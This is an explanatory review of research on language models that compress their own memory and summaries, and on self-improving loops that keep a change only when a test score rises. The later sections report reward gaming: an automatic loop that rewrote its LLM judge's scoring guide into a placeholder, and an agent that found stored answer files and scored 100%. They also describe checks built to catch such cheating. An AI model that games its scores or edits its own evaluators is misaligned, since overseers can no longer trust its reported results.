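Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, used this method on a model that reads documents far longer than its context window. Software cuts the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step, the model reads the question Q, the current chunk C(t) and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one:

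M(t) = F(Q, C(t), M(t−1))

After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the final memory. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The model makes several attempts at each question, and every memory in an attempt gets the same credit, equal to that attempt's reward minus the average for the group. If success is rewarded with 1 and failure with 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each memory in the successful attempts gets 0.75 and each memory in the others gets −0.25. A useless memory in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful one, but over many questions the useful memories appear more often in successful attempts.

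Yu and colleagues trained two models on documents of about 60,000 tokens, which take about 12 overwrites, and then tested them on much longer ones. The last column shows results for a model with a one-million-token window that read the whole document at once.

| Document length (tokens) | Overwrites | MemAgent, 14 billion weights | MemAgent, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5-14B-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
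| 7,000 | 2 | 80.5% | 81.3% | 60.2% |
| 56,000 | 12 | 83.6% | 80.5% | 57.0% |
| 448,000 | 90 | 79.7% | 76.6% | 8.6% |
| 896,000 | 180 | 75.8% | 74.2% | 0% |
| 3.5 million | 700 | 71.1% | 71.9% | Not tested |

The memory procedure alone doesn't explain this. Without the training, the procedure still beat reading the whole document, but its accuracy fell substantially as documents got longer.

The trained models also lose accuracy. The larger model fell from 83.6% to 71.1%, which would mean about one loss in 4,000 overwrites if each extra overwrite carried the same risk of losing the answer. Even at that low rate, accuracy would fall to about 16% at 35 million tokens. The estimate is rough because the scores are consistent with a test of only 128 questions, which would give each score a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

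Old facts did not seem especially likely to be lost. In one test, Yu and colleagues put some of the key information at the start of the document and the rest at the end. At 448,000 tokens, the larger model scored 6 points higher than it did with random placement, so the early facts had generally survived about 90 overwrites.

### The model knows the question in advance

This success is consistent with the lower bounds that Tirmazi and colleagues proved for compaction, which apply when the summariser doesn't know what it will be asked. MemAgent is given the question at every step, and nearly all of the document is irrelevant to it, so a thousand tokens are plenty for the few relevant facts. An assistant that takes notes for later conversations doesn't know what its user will ask.

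Yu and colleagues tested question answering, searches for facts hidden in long texts, and summaries of government reports and meetings. The summaries come closest to an open-ended memory, but the score only counted words and phrases shared with a reference summary, so it didn't test whether anyone could later work from them.

Even when a model knows the question, rewarding its final answer doesn't always stop it from storing irrelevant material. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, found that MemAgent's memory soon reached its 1,024-token limit on a long document because the model kept adding to it from irrelevant chunks. In their version, the model first decides whether a chunk contains anything useful. If it decides not, software keeps the old memory unchanged.

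With a model of 3 billion weights, this raised accuracy on one of the hardest search tasks from 44% to 91%. With 7 billion weights, it made almost no difference on questions that combine several facts (75.6%, compared with 76.1%). The model needed a separate reward for these decisions. With only the rewards for the whole attempt, it went back to updating on irrelevant chunks. The separate reward requires knowing which chunks contain the evidence, which is easy in an artificial test but hard in real agent tasks. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to question answering.

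Other systems from 2026 use different rewards. *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* gives every memory update the reward earned by the final answer, and extends from training at about 20,000 tokens to tests at 1.75 million. *InfoMem* also rewards the final memory directly, for how much it helps the model produce the expected answer. The paper warns that this may favour memories that point to the answer but omit important qualifications. The written lessons about heating similarly lost the conditions under which they held. *MemReread* lets the model reread the source. When all attempts at a question succeed, training favours those with fewer rereadings, and when all fail, it favours those with more.

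### A closed loop that keeps improving

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model to work from its own summaries, without outside information. The model reasons about a problem, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and starts again from the problem and the summary. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 40% with the 16,000-token budget used in training to nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens.

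This shows that a closed loop need not degrade. The software supplies the original problem in every round, so a bad summary can mislead the model but can't erase the question. Wu and colleagues also argue that models solve a problem more easily from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch, and training strengthens this advantage. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but the trained model also did better than the original on a set of science problems.

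### Coding models trained on their own summaries

Programming suits this training because tests can check the finished work. When Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, the reward for the finished task applies to everything the model wrote along the way, including its compaction summaries (Cassano and Rush, *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cursor, March 2026).

Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while Cursor's best untrained method used a prompt of several thousand tokens and produced summaries of more than 5,000. On Cursor's own benchmark, the trained summaries halved the errors caused by compaction. In one task, an early version worked for 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor, and at one point reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000.

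In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training with compaction from the effect of rewarding the summaries. They tested two GLM models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which involve fixing bugs in real software. All the results below are with compaction on.

| Reinforcement learning | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Without compaction | 48.2% | 62.5% |
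| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 56.0% | 66.4% |

Most of the gain came from practice at continuing from a summary. Rewarding the summaries added less than two points here, though it added 4.5 and 7.8 points on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ordinary training can improve a model's programming without improving its use of its own summaries. In the second row, it raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5% without compaction, but with compaction the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one.

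In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model to choose when to compact its context as well as what to keep. Training on choices corrected by a stronger model raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 30.4% to 32.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.6%. Some of that gain is probably general improvement at programming, but the trained model's score dropped when the researchers ignored its requests to compact, so compaction also contributed. The untrained model scored 28.8% when it compacted at a fixed length, which was worse than when it kept everything.

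These experiments cover few rounds. Li and colleagues allowed at most three compactions per task, and the untrained GLM-4.7-Flash averaged about one. The reward also depends on whether the code works. If a summary drops the user's request to leave the payments folder alone, the reward doesn't fall unless a test checks that folder. Salle and colleagues found that untrained summaries lose such rules most often. None of these systems has been tested as an assistant that keeps notes for months without being able to predict what they will be needed for.

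### Keep the change only if the score rises

A developer who can't retrain the model can still test what it writes. In the simplest version, the loop proposes a new text, software measures its score S on a set of tasks, and the new text replaces the old one only if S is higher than the best score so far, B:

B(t+1) = max(B(t), S(t+1))

B, the score of the stored text, can never fall. If it has a ceiling, such as 100%, it must converge, because any sequence that never falls and has a ceiling approaches a limit. On a test of 100 tasks with one point each, the score has only 101 possible values, so it can rise at most 100 times. Since the stored text changes only when its score rises, it also changes at most 100 times and then stays the same. This guarantee holds however badly the model writes, and few others about these loops are as strong.

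Accepting rewrites that tie on score weakens the guarantee. B still converges, but the text can keep changing among versions with equal scores, and anything the tests don't cover can drift.

The best score a loop has recorded, B, can rise without any improvement in true quality. Suppose a loop writes 20 versions of a notes file, and an agent using any of them would solve 60% of tasks in the long run. If the developer tests each version on 100 tasks, chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the best of the 20 scores will average about 69%, nine points above the true rate. With 200 versions, the best score would average about 73%. With 20 versions and 1,000 tasks each, it would average about 63%.

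The rule can also replace a good version with a worse one. If the current version has a true accuracy of 60% and scored 60 out of 100, a version with a true accuracy of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring higher. With ten such candidates, the chance that at least one scores higher is about 76%.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The idea of a program that changes itself only for the better is older than language models. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) traces it to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change increases its expected success. Practical agents can't produce such proofs, so their designers use tests instead.

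In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They ran the improver on its own code, then ran each new improver on itself. They scored each improver by the average quality of its solutions to a test problem that involved finding a hidden pattern in strings of bits with some wrong labels.

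With GPT-4, average performance rose over the first few rounds, though not in every run. One improved version of the improver also did better than the original on five other problems. It scored 75% on a standard logic puzzle, while the original scored 21%.

Average performance fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%, even though the original improver scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). Some of the methods GPT-3.5 proposed, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improver's longer code.

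In STOP, the rule that picks the highest score was part of the code being rewritten, so it could not reliably keep the loop from getting worse. The outer loop adopted whatever the current improver returned, without comparing it with the best earlier one. Some GPT-3.5 runs also selected an improver that returned its input unchanged. Such an improver returns itself when run on itself, so the loop has reached a fixed point and can't improve any further.

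A weakness in the scoring code also gave one solution an "accuracy" of over 1,000% after it returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring solution would keep this one indefinitely.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent still more freedom by letting it read and change its own running code, including the part that decides how to make changes. The agent can measure its score, but no fixed rule makes it undo a change that lowers the score, so the model has to choose whether to undo it. With GPT-3.5 solving the tasks, the resulting agent scored 64% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for simple step-by-step prompting and 53% for an earlier automated design method. On difficult science questions, it scored 34.9%, about the same as the earlier method's 34.6%.

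Current systems usually keep the comparison outside the agent's control. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes instructions for building a context, and another follows them to rewrite a set of files. Software then compares each round's new context with the best earlier one on separate validation data and keeps the better one. If a rewrite lost most of the content, as in the Dynamic Cheatsheet run, it would probably score badly and the old files would stay in use.

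Across five fields, including finance, medicine and law, this system beat earlier methods by an average of 17% in relative terms. The final contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. We can't attribute the whole gain to the comparison step, because the agents could also redesign how they learned from each task. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* cautions that when systems select their own successors by benchmark, higher scores don't establish that an agent is safe or that it has improved on other kinds of task.

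### When a model supplies the score

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, from September 2026, describes months of automatic prompt rewriting for contract review and code assessment. Fitting the prompt to keywords favoured by the LLM judge raised the share of explanations that passed from 23% to 80%, but did not improve the agent's precision.

In an early prototype, the loop rewrote the instructions of the judge, which scored code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because people's scores were often near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the rule for accepting changes, working as designed, kept the broken version.

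Wrong labels did similar damage. Because of a data error, a contract with missing tax clauses was labelled acceptable. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

The judge agreed with the labels on 80% of its tuning cases but only 51.9% of the full set. This looks like overfitting, though part of the drop may come from a change of labeller. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. If the tuning cases were those 15, the judge matched the labels on 12 of them and on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

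Four rounds of rewriting the judge's scoring guide brought no improvement. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five cases out of 54.

### Fresh tests, fixed checks and saved versions

A fresh test set corrects the error from picking the luckiest version. In the example with 20 equal versions, the winner would average 60% on 100 new tasks, and the nine-point gain would disappear. But if the developer then uses the same tasks to choose among further versions, the winner's score on them will be inflated too.

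Small held-out sets give little protection. In its largest test, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* held out 19 of 100 cases. A round of rewriting raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases, which the paper treats as good evidence of real improvement. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged prompt often changed the result by one case.

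Fixed checks are rules written in ordinary code, so persuasive wording can't get a rewrite past them. In the same study, they reject a rewrite that breaks the required output format, adds too many examples, or tells the agent to read files it shouldn't. Code also cancels any change that lowers the measured pass rate, even if a model has approved it. Over about 50 rounds, these controls stopped 13 changes. Six of them had passed a model's review and then made results worse, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

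Such checks catch only the problems that whoever wrote them thought of. The study therefore also includes impossible cases, which an agent can pass only by cheating. The value of these cases became clear by accident, when an agent found stored answer files and scored 100% on 47 contracts, including one whose expected answer made no sense. The same agent scored 68% without access to those files.

Saving earlier versions lets developers undo a bad change after someone notices it. After finding the wrong tax label, for instance, the developers could have restored the old prompt instead of asking a model to reconstruct the missing rules. Ye and colleagues' system stores every version with its scores, so a developer could also retest old versions on new tasks. But a saved version, like an archived history, helps only if something prompts a return to it, and restoring it can't take back an email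 the agent has already sent.

Testing every change takes a lot of compute. In the 100-case run, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose the failures and to write and review a change, and about 45 million to test it. That much testing can be justified for a prompt that a company will use thousands of times. It would be far out of proportion for one person's assistant, which may edit its notes several times a day, and there is usually no set of tasks for measuring whether the notes have improved.
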